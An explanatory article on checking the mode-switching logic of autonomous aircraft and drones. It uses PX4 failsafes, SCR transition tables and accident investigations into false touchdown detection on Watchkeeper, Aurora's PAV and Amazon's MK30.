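# Assurance of autonomous aircraft: checking mode-switching logic before and during flight

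## Flight modes, states and transitions

An autonomous aircraft flies some or all of its route without a person moving the controls. The term covers both delivery drones of a few kilograms and large military aircraft, and many of the methods for checking them began with airliner autopilots. The mode-switching logic, or mode logic, is the part of the aircraft's software that determines what it does at a given moment (climb, follow a route, wait, land) and what makes it switch to something else. An error in this logic can bring down an aircraft whose motors and sensors are working properly. Assurance means finding such errors and giving others, including regulators, good reason to believe that the logic is safe enough to fly.

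Engineers can check mode logic systematically because its designers fix most of its responses before the flight. *Challenges and Opportunities in UAS Mission and Contingency Management* (Nagarajan, Dauer and Holzapfel, 2026) describes how drones divide the work between two systems. A mission management system carries out the flight plan that the operator uploaded, and a contingency management system starts a prepared procedure when something goes wrong, such as a failed radio link or low energy. These procedures react to particular events and do not reconsider whether a delivery, for example, is still worth making. Nagarajan and colleagues regard this as a limit on what drones can do, but it helps assurance because engineers can list all the responses and examine each one.

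### The basic terms

A *state* is one of a finite set of situations that the control software can be in, such as CRUISE or LAND. A *flight mode* is a state that the operator knows by name and that determines who or what commands the aircraft and which control laws run. (A control law is the formula that turns a wanted movement into motor commands.) Many other states never appear on an operator's screen. For example, an autopilot counting down the seconds before it reacts to a lost link is in a separate state, but the operator may see only the word "Hold".

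A *transition* is a change from one state to another, started by an event called its *trigger*. A *guard* is a condition that must be true for the trigger to cause the transition. An *action* is anything the software does during the change, such as sending a warning or stopping the motors. A *failsafe* is an automatic transition to a safer mode after a fault or a breached limit.

In mathematical form, a state machine consists of a set of states *S*, a set of events *E* and a next-state function δ, which takes a state and an event and returns the next state:

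δ : *S* × *E* → *S*

Guards depend on further quantities, such as battery charge or the time since the last radio message. If *V* stands for all the values these quantities can take, the function becomes

δ : *S* × *E* × *V* → *S*

Because δ is a function, it returns exactly one next state for every combination. An event that changes nothing still has an entry, in which the next state equals the present one. Designers sometimes leave an entry out, and when that combination occurs, the aircraft behaves in a way nobody chose.

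### An invented delivery drone

A small delivery drone, invented for the purpose, can serve as the example. It has six states. In GROUND the motors are off. In TAKEOFF the drone climbs vertically, in CRUISE it follows its route, and in HOLD it hovers on the spot. RETURN takes it back to its base, and LAND takes it straight down until it touches the ground. Six events can trigger a transition:

| Event | Meaning | Next state, if the drone is in CRUISE |
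|---|---|---|
| link lost | No message is arriving from the operator's station | HOLD |
| battery low | Charge has fallen below a set level | RETURN |
| geofence breach | The drone has crossed the edge of its permitted airspace | RETURN |
| position lost | The position estimate is too poor to navigate by | LAND |
| pilot takeover | A person on the ground claims control | HOLD, to await instructions |
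| touchdown detected | The software infers contact with the ground | CRUISE (no change) |

A normal flight also needs steps such as the launch order and arrival at the customer's address. A full specification would count these as events too, but the example leaves them to the flight plan, so *E* holds only the six events above. In the drawing below, the left side shows a normal flight and the right side shows the failsafe path after a lost link. Square brackets mark a guard.

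```
GROUND
  |  launch order
TAKEOFF
  |  cruising height reached
CRUISE ------- link lost -------> HOLD
  |                                 |  link lost [down for 20 s]
  |  destination reached          RETURN
  |                                 |  base reached
LAND <------------------------------+
  |  touchdown detected
GROUND
```

While the link is down, the software raises a "link lost" event on every control cycle. The first event moves the drone from CRUISE to HOLD. In HOLD, the event has no effect until the link has been down for 20 seconds. The guard then becomes true and the drone starts for its base.

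### Several state machines on one aircraft

A real drone runs more than one state machine. *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions* (Chambers, Russell Bernal and colleagues, 2026) describes the layers of a typical small drone. The flight controller, or autopilot, is the bottom layer, and it reads the sensors and drives the motors. The mission application is the layer above, and it holds the states of the job. For example, *sm_cl_px4_mr_test_1*, a published test application from ROS, a widely used software framework for robots, arms the motors, climbs to 5 metres, flies to a waypoint, orbits three times, returns and lands. A person with a handheld controller can interrupt the application by switching the autopilot to another mode. An analyst can model the person as a state machine too, with states such as "watching" and "flying".

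PX4, one of the two most widely used open-source autopilots, gives its modes short internal names. Four of them matter most here, and PX4's *Flight Modes (Multicopter)* explains what each one does:

| PX4 mode | Operator's name | Who commands | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| OFFBOARD | Offboard | An outside computer | Follows a stream of position, velocity or attitude targets |
| POSCTL | Position | A person with control sticks | Moves as the sticks direct; brakes and hovers when the person lets go |
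| RTL | Return | The autopilot | Climbs to a safe height, flies to a safe place and lands |
| LAND | Land | The autopilot | Lands immediately |

If the invented drone's six states belonged to an application on top of PX4, its CRUISE would run under OFFBOARD. According to PX4's *Offboard Mode (Generic/All Frames)*, the outside computer must already be sending "proof of life" messages twice a second before the autopilot can enter that mode. If the messages stop for longer than a set time, the autopilot leaves OFFBOARD and starts a failsafe. This check can miss a loss of targets, because an application that connects through ROS 2 can send its proof of life separately from its targets, and PX4 does not react if the targets alone stop coming. A person can also end OFFBOARD by moving the sticks quickly. At the default setting in version 1.18, moving a stick through half its travel in about half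 a second switches a multicopter to POSCTL.

Other modes have guards too, and the effect of an unmet guard depends on when it fails. According to PX4's *Flight Modes (Developers)*, before flight the motors will not arm, in flight the pilot cannot select the mode, and if the aircraft is already in the mode, a failsafe starts. When a multicopter flying autonomously loses position, PX4 first tries Return, which needs a global position and a known home. If Return is unavailable, it tries Land, which needs only a local position estimate. If there is no position estimate at all, it descends.

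Two state machines together have far more states than either one alone. PX4's simulation tool lists 15 modes, so pairing them with the states of a six-state application gives 90 combinations, not counting timers or the operator. Many of these combinations should never occur. For example, if the application is in CRUISE while the autopilot is in LAND, the application is sending route targets to an aircraft that is landing. The operator may also lose track of the combination. Chambers and colleagues cite a 2020 crash in which poor GPS and compass signals moved a drone out of position control and the operator did not at first notice.

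### Two timers on one link

The same paper gives an example of how the layers interact. A developer sets the autopilot's lost-signal failsafe to 60 seconds and the application's to 20 seconds, so that the application has a chance to recover or change the mission before the autopilot's failsafe triggers.

Suppose both layers watch the same link, and it drops at time zero. At 20 seconds the application goes from HOLD to RETURN and starts sending targets that lead the drone home. The autopilot is still in OFFBOARD and follows them. The autopilot's failsafe triggers only if the link is still down at 60 seconds, at which point the autopilot leaves OFFBOARD. PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration* explains that, by default, most failsafes first pause in Hold to give the operator time to notice and override before the chosen action starts. With that action set to Return, a drone already halfway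 home would stop in the air, wait, perhaps climb to the autopilot's own return height, and then carry on, possibly by another route, even though both layers were behaving as specified. The application may still be in its RETURN state and sending targets, but they no longer have any effect.

The arrangement also depends on settings that somebody else may have chosen. DeltaQuad's *Data Link Loss Failsafe Trigger*, a manual page from a commercial drone maker, gives a default of 60 seconds followed by Return, which fits the example. *GCS Failsafe*, from the other main open-source autopilot, ArduPilot, gives a default of only 5 seconds for a lost ground station. With that failsafe switched on, the autopilot would react 15 seconds before the application's timer ran out, and the application's recovery plan would never start.

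PX4 has a newer interface that removes some of these difficulties. Applications register their own named modes with the autopilot, and PX4 integrates those modes into its failsafe state machine so that only one program commands the aircraft at a time.

### Three questions

The specification itself can be wrong. The invented drone's six events include "link lost" but nothing for a link that comes back. After a two-second dropout, the drone goes to HOLD, the event stops recurring, and the drone hovers there until a person intervenes or the battery runs low. According to the PX4 project, its ordinary geofence failsafe acts only after the aircraft has crossed the boundary, so "return on breach" is the wrong rule wherever the boundary must hold. Version 2.0, now in development, adds an inner boundary. The margin between the two must leave a multicopter room to stop, which takes at least *v*²/2*a*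 for a speed *v* and a braking deceleration *a*. At 12 metres per second and 3 metres per second squared, that is 24 metres. The right response also depends on where the aircraft is flying. Nagarajan and colleagues discuss a plan for deliveries to an offshore wind farm in which the last resort is a deliberate crash into the sea. The same rule would be unacceptable on a humanitarian flight, where there may be no known safe place to crash and later supply flights may need the aircraft.

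Software can depart from its specification if a programmer leaves out a transition, reverses a guard or enters a timeout in the wrong unit. Settings matter as much as code, because changing a parameter changes the transition function δ even when the program stays the same. PX4's *Failsafe State Machine Simulation* lets an engineer try combinations of settings and faults in a web browser, using the same code that runs on the aircraft. The engineer enters the intended mode, which a pilot, ground station or script has commanded, and sees whether the failsafe logic overrides it.

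An event such as "touchdown detected" is a conclusion that the software draws from sensor readings, and it can be wrong. PX4's *Land Detector Configuration* describes three stages of landing detection for a multicopter, "ground contact", "maybe landed" and "landed", each of which adds tighter conditions to the one before. Ground contact requires, among other things, low thrust and no vertical or horizontal movement. Each condition must hold for 300 milliseconds, and if the aircraft has no sensor to check a condition, the detector treats it as true. If someone has set the hover throttle wrongly, the detector can report ground contact during a descent, which briefly reduces thrust in mid-air. Missing information can also disable a failsafe. PX4 can send a drone home when the remaining flight time falls to the time needed to get back, but if nobody has entered the battery's capacity, there may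 be no estimate of remaining time. Without that estimate, according to PX4's documentation, this failsafe never triggers and gives no warning, which leaves only the simpler check on battery level.

To check the specification, engineers start with hazard analysis, a structured search for what could go wrong, and then check the transition table for gaps and contradictions. Model checking, an automatic search of every reachable state of a model, can show whether the specified logic ever violates a stated property. Engineers check whether the software follows the specification mainly by testing, and use coverage measures to see how much of the logic the tests have exercised. This is also the main target of SaFUZZ, the tool with which Chambers and colleagues inject mode changes and faults into simulated flights. They consider formal verification impractical for a whole drone and see its present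 use in well-defined components. A proof about the model cannot establish that the software's picture of the flight matches the world. The model takes "touchdown detected" as an input and cannot represent a drone that is still in the air when that event arrives, unless its designers include that possibility. Checking the match requires flight trials, independent sensors, and runtime monitors that check stated properties while the aircraft flies. Run-time assurance also hands control to a trusted recovery function when a monitor finds a violation. An assurance case then sets out all of this evidence as one argument for a regulator.

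## Accidents caused by false detection of landing

In the hypothetical drone, the event "touchdown detected" switches the software from LAND to GROUND and stops the motors, which would make the drone crash if it were still at height. Since 2014, at least five real aircraft have switched from an airborne state to a ground state while still flying: two British military aircraft, a prototype air taxi and two delivery drones.

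### How Watchkeeper detected touchdown

Watchkeeper is a British Army surveillance aircraft with an 11-metre wingspan and a maximum mass of 500 kilograms. It lands automatically, and the crew in the ground station can send it commands but cannot move its control surfaces directly. A prototype had a mechanical switch on the main landing gear to show when the wheels were carrying weight. Thales UK, the main contractor, replaced this switch with software because the same part had sometimes failed on an earlier aircraft, and because Watchkeeper had to use rough airstrips that were likely to damage the switch. A switch remained on the nose wheel, but it only kept the laser and radar from operating on the ground, and the landing logic did not use it.

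The Defence Safety Authority's *Service Inquiry Watchkeeper 006* (2016), the work of a military panel, gives the guard that replaced the switch. It had three conditions:

1. The aircraft had passed the Connect Point, the last waypoint before the landing approach.
2. A "ground touch window" was open. In a normal landing the window opened when the laser altimeters under the fuselage had read less than 1 metre for a tenth of a second.
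3. For a tenth of a second, *d* − *q* was greater than 7.

Here *d* is the change in vertical load from steady flight, in metres per second squared, and *q* is the pitch rate, in degrees per second. In a real landing, the main wheels hit first, which raises *d*, and then the nose drops, which makes *q* negative. If *d* is 4 and *q* is −5, *d* − *q* is 9 and the condition holds.

The third condition is a problem because one term can make up for the other. If the nose drops at 12 degrees per second, the condition holds for any *d* above −5. At −5 the wings carry only about half the usual load, as they might when an aircraft tips into a descent. A landing increases the load, so the guard could accept a movement quite unlike a landing.

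After the first touch, the software allowed for a bounce, which it registered if the load fell slightly below normal. When the load then rose about 1 metre per second squared above normal, again for a tenth of a second, the software registered "on ground" and could not register another bounce during that approach. Only an aborted landing would reset it to "in air". Once the aircraft was 7 metres above the runway, the "on ground" state made the tail surfaces push the nose down, which on a real runway gives the nose wheel enough grip to steer.

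There was also a time limit. If the aircraft had not begun its landing roll within 2.8 seconds of the window opening, it abandoned the landing and climbed away.

### The two Watchkeeper crashes

The first aircraft, WK031, crashed at West Wales Airport on 16 October 2014. According to FlightGlobal, the civilian crew worried that the laser altimeters would misread over a wet runway and that the software would abort the approach when it found a height discrepancy. They overrode that abort and then selected "master override", which disables all automatic aborts.

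Master override also changed the touchdown guard. If the software detected an altimeter fault late in the approach, it disqualified both altimeters and began accepting signs of touchdown at 20 metres instead of 1 metre, to allow for errors in GPS height. At its approach speed of about 55 knots, on its normal descent path, Watchkeeper takes about 18 seconds to descend from 20 metres, and less than a second and a half for the last metre. Any jolt in those 18 seconds could count as a touchdown. A gust jolted WK031, the software registered a touchdown, and the aircraft pitched into the runway from 10 to 15 feet. The crew's display showed a landing, and they learned of the crash from a radio call.

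The second aircraft, WK006, crashed at Boscombe Down on 2 November 2015, in fog and very low cloud. The altimeters switched on at the Connect Point, about 110 metres up. Their manufacturer gives them an effective range of 50 metres and a maximum of 80, so they were unlikely to measure the true height there. On all three approaches, they picked up a reflection from cloud just below the aircraft.

On the first approach the window opened but the aircraft registered no touch, and the time limit ended the attempt. On the second it registered a touch and a bounce before the time limit again sent it round. The crew then selected master override. The recorded data for the third approach show what followed:

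| Time | True height | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 15:49:46.00 | 362 ft | Altimeters read 0.34 m and 0.94 m; the window opens |
| 15:49:47.20 | | The nose drops towards the descent path; "ground touch" |
| 15:49:47.25 | | "Bounce" |
| 15:49:48.80 | | Time limit expires; master override blocks the abort |
| 15:49:49.50 | 325 ft | "On ground" |
| 15:50:25.50 | 136 ft | Height check fails; the software disqualifies both altimeters |
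| 15:50:46.35 | 23 ft | Touchdown actions begin |
| 15:50:48.00 | 0 ft | Impact, 35 degrees nose down |

WK006 flew for 57 seconds with its software in the wrong state and no visible sign of a fault. After 36 of those seconds, the software compared the altimeters with other height information and rejected them, but it did not recheck the state change that their readings had made possible. A designer who lets a reading change a state has to decide what happens to that state if the reading later proves false, and Watchkeeper's logic made no provision for this.

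A crude plausibility check would have caught the error. The software registered a touch 1.2 seconds after the Connect Point. To have landed by then, the aircraft would have had to fall 110 metres at an average of 92 metres per second, more than three times its airspeed. The panel criticised the software for not checking the altimeters' readings against barometric or GPS height when it first used the altimeters.

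### Overriding the abort logic

Watchkeeper's manual lists 20 conditions that would automatically end a landing attempt. The crew could override 12 of them individually. They had overridden the ground-proximity abort before the first approach because their reference cards prescribed it for low cloud. The 2.8-second limit could not be overridden individually, so the crew could bypass it only with master override, which also removed every other automatic protection.

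To the crew in the ground station, the limit looked like an obstacle. It had twice triggered the caution "LAND STATUS TIMEOUT", which did not indicate that the software had begun checking for touchdown at over 300 feet. The word "jump" also appeared briefly on their display, but they did not have the full description of the logic that would have explained it.

It makes sense to give a crew such an override because an aircraft short of fuel may have to land in conditions that would normally make it go around. The manufacturer recommended master override where another circuit would increase the risk to life. WK006 was not short of fuel, as it had taken off with enough for about 14 hours and had flown for less than five. The panel judged the selection of master override premature and counted it as a contributory factor, but also found that the crew had poor documentation and no stated cloud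 limits for landing.

The override's design was also flawed, because it removed the automatic ways of leaving a false "on ground" state but did not stop the system from entering one. The crew could still have reset the state with the abort command, but they had no reason to use it during those 57 seconds because the approach looked normal.

Thales had identified the problem after the first crash. In February 2015 the Military Aviation Authority issued safety advice about the software, and Thales suggested several changes, including adding a physical switch on the wheels and removing or modifying touchdown detection while master override was on. Removing it would have prevented false detections in that mode, but the aircraft would then have needed another way to recognise a real landing. The defence ministry's project team treated the advice as a capability issue rather than a safety issue.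 It reasoned that an aircraft that falsely detected a landing would probably crash on the runway, where it was unlikely to hurt anyone, and that the weather of the first accident was unlikely to recur. The work stalled, and WK006 crashed less than nine months after the advice.

The director general of the Defence Safety Authority (2016) considered this reasoning unusual for an aircraft safety case. The reasoning also treated the gust as the hazard, but cloud and an ordinary manoeuvre were enough to cause the second crash without a gust.

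### A prototype air taxi and two delivery drones

Aurora Flight Sciences' Passenger Air Vehicle (PAV) was an uncrewed prototype of an electric air taxi with eight lift motors. During a test at Manassas, Virginia, on 4 June 2019, engineers noticed data dropouts and abnormal motor speeds. They decided to end the flight, and the pilot commanded an automatic landing. After a short descent, the motors went to idle, and the aircraft fell onto the runway and broke its tail booms.

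The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* describes a guard under which the autopilot entered "ground" mode if either the squat switches closed or it measured a spike in jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. Squat switches are contacts in the landing gear that close under the aircraft's weight. The airframe had begun to vibrate at one of its natural frequencies, the vibration reached the flight controller, and the jerk briefly passed the threshold. Aurora had set the threshold from earlier acceleration measurements, which this vibration exceeded. The aircraft carried a radar altimeter, but the ground-detection logic did not use it in this test configuration. The report records no change to the logic after the crash.

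The command to land was cautious, but the automatic landing sequence included ground detection, so the command put the aircraft in a state where a vibration could stop its motors. Similarly, the invented drone's table has it ignore "touchdown detected" in CRUISE, but a failsafe that switches it to LAND makes a false touchdown dangerous. Failsafes tend to act when something is already wrong with the aircraft or its sensors, which is also when false readings are more likely.

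Two of Amazon's MK30 delivery drones made the same error with a different sensor on 16 December 2024. Both cut their motors in the air during test flights, one at 217 feet and the other at 183 feet. According to NTSB report WPR25LA063, a software update had made the drones' lidar, which measures height with laser pulses, more likely to misread in rain. Because of the false readings, the software registered a landing and switched to its landed state, which stopped the motors.

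Bloomberg News reported in May 2025 that the MK30's predecessor had squat switches and that Amazon had left them off the new model. Amazon called the reporting misleading and said it was irresponsible to assume that replacing one system with another would have prevented a past accident. Amazon is right that the switches would have helped only if the software had required them to agree with the lidar. On the PAV, either signal was enough to indicate a landing, so working squat switches did not prevent the crash. If the MK30 had required both signals, rain alone could not have caused it to detect a landing 200 feet up, because rain would not have closed the switch. Amazon paused its drone deliveries in January 2025 to update the software and resumed them after US regulators approved the change.

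A third MK30 crash, on 21 February 2025, involved a landing but no known false detection. Amazon was testing how the drone would land if another aircraft came near during its climb away from a delivery. Staff placed a cart in the delivery area and flew a second drone overhead. The MK30 detected the second drone, descended, hit the cart and came to rest on the ground. It then made an unplanned climb, began to oscillate and crashed. The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* on this flight attributes the crash to the failure to keep clear of the cart and does not explain the climb. The drone might have climbed because its software had not registered the landing, or because it had registered the landing and gone on to the next step of the delivery.

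### What agreement between sensors is worth

Suppose a drone has two sensors that can indicate touchdown, and that each gives a false indication on 1 flight in 1,000. Write *p* for that chance. If either sensor can trigger the transition, the chance of a false landing is

1 − (1 − *p*)² = 2*p* − *p*² ≈ 2 in 1,000

A second sensor used in this way doubles the risk. If both sensors must agree, and their errors are independent, the chance is

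*p*² = 1 in 1,000,000

The requirement for agreement has a price, because sensors can also miss a real touchdown. If each sensor misses 1 landing in 1,000, the figures change places:

| Rule | False landing | Missed landing |
|---|---|---|
| Either of two sensors | 2 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Both of two sensors | 1 in 1,000,000 | 2 in 1,000 |
| Any two of three sensors | 3 in 1,000,000 | 3 in 1,000,000 |

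A delivery drone that fails to detect that it has landed sits on the customer's lawn with its propellers turning, and may tip over or take off again. When Watchkeeper failed to detect touchdown, it automatically climbed away from a runway it had already reached. These failures are serious, but falsely detecting a landing at 200 feet destroys the aircraft and endangers anyone below. That is a reason to require both sensors to indicate a landing before the aircraft acts on it, or to add a third sensor despite its cost and weight.

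All the one-in-a-million figures depend on independence, and weather can remove it. Suppose it rains on 1 flight in 100, and each sensor gives a false indication on 1 rainy flight in 10 and never in dry weather. Each still has an average error rate of 1 in 1,000. Even if the two sensors err independently of each other once it is raining, the chance that both are wrong on a given flight is

0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 in 10,000

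That is a hundred times the figure for independent errors. If rain always makes both sensors wrong at the same time, the chance is 1 in 1,000 and the second sensor adds nothing. Engineers call this a common cause, and it can also affect a whole fleet. The two MK30s had the same software and flew in the same rain, so a second drone offered little protection against what had brought down the first.

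Two accelerometers bolted to one airframe are exposed to the same resonant vibration, so a second one on the PAV would probably have registered the same spike. The radar altimeter measured height, which the vibration did not change. Two sensors protect against this kind of error only if they measure different things and no single condition disturbs both.

Watchkeeper's guard against false detection of landing required a movement of the aircraft as well as height readings from two laser altimeters, but both conditions were met in the air. The altimeters gave a false height because both pointed at the same cloud. The cloud could not cause the movement, but the flight plan did. The altimeters came on at the Connect Point, and in the same few seconds the aircraft lowered its nose to reach the descent path. The false height and the misleading movement therefore occurred together on two approaches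 out of three. The panel noted that crews might reduce the risk by placing the last waypoints so that the aircraft did not need to pitch down at that point.

A guard can also require a reading to persist. An incident with a Tekever AR5, a twin-engined surveillance drone, shows why this helps, although it involved no false landing. On 29 December 2020 both engines stopped as the aircraft prepared to land at Lydd in Kent, and a pilot on the ground glided it to the runway. The British accident investigation agency (AAIB, 2021) found that electrical noise had probably corrupted a value on the radio channel that carried the engine-off command. The autopilot received 50 values a second on that channel, and a single one above the threshold was enough to stop both engines. If noise corrupted one value in a million this way, the engines would stop about once every five and a half hours within range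 of the pilot's transmitter.

The fix was to require ten consecutive engine-off values, which takes a fifth of a second. Tekever had identified this fix six months earlier, after the same fault appeared in a ground test, but had judged it not critical because a hardware change seemed to have eliminated the noise. After the incident, Tekever updated the whole fleet.

Requiring a reading to persist filters out brief glitches but does little against a lasting error. Watchkeeper's tenth-of-a-second requirements did not prevent false detections caused by a cloud or by a manoeuvre that took more than a second. For the invented drone, it would be better to add a minimum time in LAND before the motors can stop. If the drone enters LAND at 60 metres and descends at 2 metres per second, it cannot reach the ground below in less than 30 seconds, whatever the lidar reads in the rain. This guard can also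 miss a real landing. If the drone comes down on a 10-metre roof, it arrives five seconds early, and its motors keep running until the time is up.

### Where each error lay

Most of these accidents combine a wrong specification with a wrong picture of the flight.

| Case | Specification | Software against specification | Picture of the flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| WK031 | Wrong: a gust at up to 20 m could count as touchdown | No departure reported | Wrong |
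| WK006 | Wrong: no check of altimeters against other heights | Followed it | Wrong |
| PAV | Wrong: a jerk spike alone was enough | No departure reported | Wrong |
| MK30, December 2024 | Wrong if the lidar could stop the motors unchecked | Unclear: an update introduced the fault | Wrong |
| MK30, February 2025 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| AR5 | Wrong: one value could stop both engines | No departure reported | Wrong: nobody had sent the command |

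WK006 is the clearest case, because the panel could compare the flight data with the written requirements. At each step, the recorded values met the stated condition and the software made the stated transition. The "flawed" software logic that the panel named as a cause of the crash was therefore a fault in the requirements. The developers had built the software to the second-highest of four safety integrity levels, which grade how far people can rely on a safety system. Tests of the code against its specification would have passed, and so might tests that exercised every condition in the guard. To find the fault, someone had to ask whether those conditions could all hold in the air.

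The December MK30 crashes are harder to classify as a software fault or a specification fault. If Amazon's specification required correct heights in rain, the updated software violated it and was at fault, but if the specification did not mention rain, the software may have met it.

The Watchkeeper panel could explain how WK006 came to register a landing, but not how many other routes led to the same state. The Defence Safety Authority's director general wrote that the logic was so complex that the panel never understood it well enough to judge. He reported the panel's view that flying with it "still carries an undefined safety risk". The inquiry recommended going beyond repairing the known fault and reviewing the logic to find every circumstance in which the aircraft could register a touchdown while still in the air. Two more Watchkeepers crashed in 2017, and Janes reports that the director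 general's successor criticised Thales and the ministry for, among other things, "not fully understanding how the Watchkeeper works". After later investigations, Thales told Forces News that it had dealt with the vast majority of the recommendations.

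## Transition tables: completeness, consistency and priority

A missing case is hard to notice in prose. For example, "If the link fails, the drone shall return to base" does not settle what a drone that is already landing should do. A transition table has a separate cell for that case, so a reviewer can see that it is empty.

Aviation engineers have used such tables since the late 1970s, when Heninger and colleagues set out the requirements for the flight program of the A-7, a US Navy attack aircraft. Their approach became the Software Cost Reduction (SCR) method. Parnas and others gave it a firmer mathematical basis, and engineers applied it to the shutdown system of a Canadian nuclear power station. *Applying the SCR Requirements Method* (Heitmeyer and Bharadwaj, 2000) reports that Lockheed used it for the C-130J transport aircraft, whose flight program had more than 250,000 lines of code.

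Parnas and Madey's version of the method separates quantities in the world from the software's data about them. Height above the ground is a monitored variable, and an altimeter reading is an input data item. Rotor speed is a controlled variable, and the command to the motor is an output data item. The system requirements relate monitored variables to controlled ones, and a separate description covers how well the sensors measure the world. Under this method, Watchkeeper would have been required to register a landing when its wheels were on the runway, and a separate description would have covered whether its altimeters and motion sensors could establish that. The actual guard merged the two by defining touchdown as a set of sensor readings.

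### Two checks on a table

*Automated Consistency Checking of Requirements Specifications* (Heitmeyer, Jeffords and Labaw, 1996) describes a program that searches SCR tables for errors. Two of its checks matter most for mode logic. Suppose an event has *n* rows in some state, with guards *g*₁ to *g*ₙ and next states *t*₁ to *t*ₙ. Let *v* stand for the quantities in the guards, such as battery charge. The symbols ∨, ∧ and ¬ mean "or", "and" and "not".

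Completeness, which SCR calls Coverage, means that at least one guard is always true:

for every *v*: *g*₁(*v*) ∨ *g*₂(*v*) ∨ … ∨ *g*ₙ(*v*)

Determinism, which SCR calls Disjointness, means that two guards with different results are never true together:

for every *v*, and every *i* and *j* with *t*ᵢ ≠ *t*ⱼ: ¬(*g*ᵢ(*v*) ∧ *g*ⱼ(*v*))

The invented drone's rows for HOLD can illustrate both checks. In this draft, *b* is the remaining charge and *r* is the charge needed to reach base, both as percentages of a full battery.

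| Trigger in HOLD | Guard | Next state | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| link lost | down for less than 20 s | HOLD | none |
| link lost | down for 20 s or more | RETURN | record the loss |
| battery low | *b* > *r* + 5 | RETURN | warn the operator |
| battery low | *b* < *r* | LAND | warn the operator |
| geofence breach | always | RETURN | warn the operator |
| position lost | always | LAND | warn the operator |
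| pilot takeover | always | HOLD | await instructions |
| touchdown detected | always | HOLD | none |

The two "link lost" rows pass both checks, but the "battery low" rows are incomplete. If the drone needs 30% to get home and has 32%, neither guard is true, so it keeps hovering. Once the charge falls below 30%, the drone lands wherever it is, although it could have reached its base a few minutes earlier.

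Suppose an engineer closes the gap by changing the guards to *b* > *r* for RETURN and *b* < *r* + 5 for LAND. At 32% both guards are true, and the drone's behaviour depends on which row the programmer put first in the code. The pair *b* ≥ *r* + 5 and *b* < *r* + 5 passes both checks.

SCR applies the completeness check only to tables that set an output from a mode and a condition. In its mode transition tables, engineers list only the events that change the mode, and any other event leaves the mode as it was. This keeps long tables readable, but a forgotten transition looks the same as a deliberate decision to change nothing. The completeness check would therefore not catch the invented drone's missing response to a restored link. The drone's table has only 36 cells, so it is worth filling in every one, including those where nothing changes.

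Heitmeyer and colleagues ran their program on a revised A-7 specification that two independent teams had already reviewed. It reported 19 errors in 36 output tables. Seventeen were real, and all of these were missing cases. Nine concerned a variable with three possible values, one of which the tables did not cover. Three more arose because the revised document used four steering phases but some tables still had the old three. Reviewers easily miss such errors because the table does not list the possible values.

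The three mode transition tables had 700 rows covering 48 modes, and the program found 57 overlaps in them. In one overlap, the same event could take the navigation system from its Inertial mode to either of two others. A few of the 57 may involve events that cannot happen in practice. The whole analysis took about four minutes on a workstation of the time.

A transition table can pass the completeness and consistency checks and still be wrong. Watchkeeper's touchdown guard produced exactly one result for any set of readings, but that result was incorrect in fog.

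### Two events at once

The invented drone has 6 states and 6 events, so its table has 36 cells. Like SCR, this count assumes that events arrive one at a time. If any combination of the six events can occur in the same control cycle, there are 2⁶ = 64 combinations and 6 × 64 = 384 cases. Six of these involve no event, and the table covers the 36 that involve a single event. It does not cover the other 342, which involve two or more events.

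Designers can reasonably assume that a pilot's switch presses occur one at a time. But a lost link lasts for many control cycles, and the battery can run low during any of them. In CRUISE, "link lost" leads to HOLD and "battery low" leads to RETURN, so the software needs a rule for choosing between the two modes when both conditions are true.

A common solution is to rank the events and follow the highest-ranking one present. The drone's designers might choose this order: position lost, pilot takeover, battery low, geofence breach, link lost, touchdown detected. The 36 cells and this ranking determine what the drone does in all 384 cases. For example, a drone in CRUISE that has lost its link and is low on battery goes to RETURN. The designers must also decide whether an event that changes nothing blocks lower-ranked events. If it does, a pilot who claims control of a drone in HOLD and then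 does nothing could keep it hovering while the battery runs down.

A fixed order can be wrong because the right response to two events together may differ from the response to either one alone. Suppose the drone is 6 kilometres from base, flies at 12 metres per second and has 12 minutes of charge left. In still air it gets home in a little over 8 minutes. Against a headwind of 7 metres per second, its ground speed is 5 metres per second and it comes down after 3.6 kilometres. The operator could send it somewhere closer if the link were working, but with the link down as well, RETURN leads to a forced landing at a place nobody chose. Reversing the order would only make the drone hover for 20 seconds before starting the same flight. It should land while it still has the charge to do so safely, but neither event leads from CRUISE to LAND. A guard like the one in the HOLD rows would help if the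 software calculated *r* for the actual wind.

Sometimes the priority order should change. "Position lost" comes first because a drone needs to know its position to hover in place or fly home. But if the drone is above a road and a nearby pilot has just taken over, the fixed order makes it land on the road, even though the pilot could steer it clear by eye. If the pilot can't see the drone, the original order is better.

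Jung and Nag, in *Automated Management of Small Unmanned Aircraft System Communications and Navigation Contingency*, propose a similar ranking after NASA's 2019 trials of traffic management for drones. They give degraded navigation priority over a lost link because the response to a lost link relies on navigation. If navigation degrades during the lost-link procedure, the drone suspends that procedure and resumes it when navigation recovers. The software therefore has to store what it interrupted as part of its state. The invented drone would need another state, such as "LAND, with RETURN suspended".

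### Thresholds, latches and the way back

If an aircraft enters and leaves a mode at the same speed, small gusts near that speed can make it switch back and forth. Engineers help prevent this by using two thresholds, which is called *hysteresis*. *Authoring, Analyzing, and Monitoring Requirements for a Lift-Plus-Cruise Aircraft*, by Pressburger, Katis and colleagues, describes requirements for a NASA concept aircraft that takes off on lifting rotors and cruises on its wings. The aircraft leaves wing-borne mode at 90 knots as it slows down, but enters that mode only above 100 knots as it speeds up. Between 90 and 100 knots, speed alone does not determine the mode, so engineers have to check the guards separately for each state.

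A *latch* keeps a condition set until something resets it. "Battery low" is a good candidate, because a battery's voltage drops under load and recovers when the motors slow down. Without a latch, a drone that had turned for home might resume its delivery a moment later. But every latch needs a transition that releases it. Watchkeeper's "on ground" state was a latch that only an aborted landing released. Latches can also arise by accident. Pressburger and colleagues generated a monitor from the requirement that the wind always stay below 30 knots. After one strong gust, the requirement could never be true again, so the warning stayed on and the team had to add a reset button.

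"Battery low" can also mean two things: the moment when the charge crosses the limit, or the whole period below it. SCR writes an event as @T(*c*) WHEN *d*, which stands for

¬*c* ∧ *c*′ ∧ *d*

where *c* is the condition's old value and *c*′ its new one. The event occurs only at the step when *c* changes from false to true while *d* holds. Suppose *c* is "charge below 30%" and *d* is "the drone is in CRUISE". If the charge crosses 30% during TAKEOFF, the event has already passed when the drone reaches CRUISE, and the drone flies on with a low battery. Raising the event on every control cycle, as the invented drone does for a lost link, avoids the problem.

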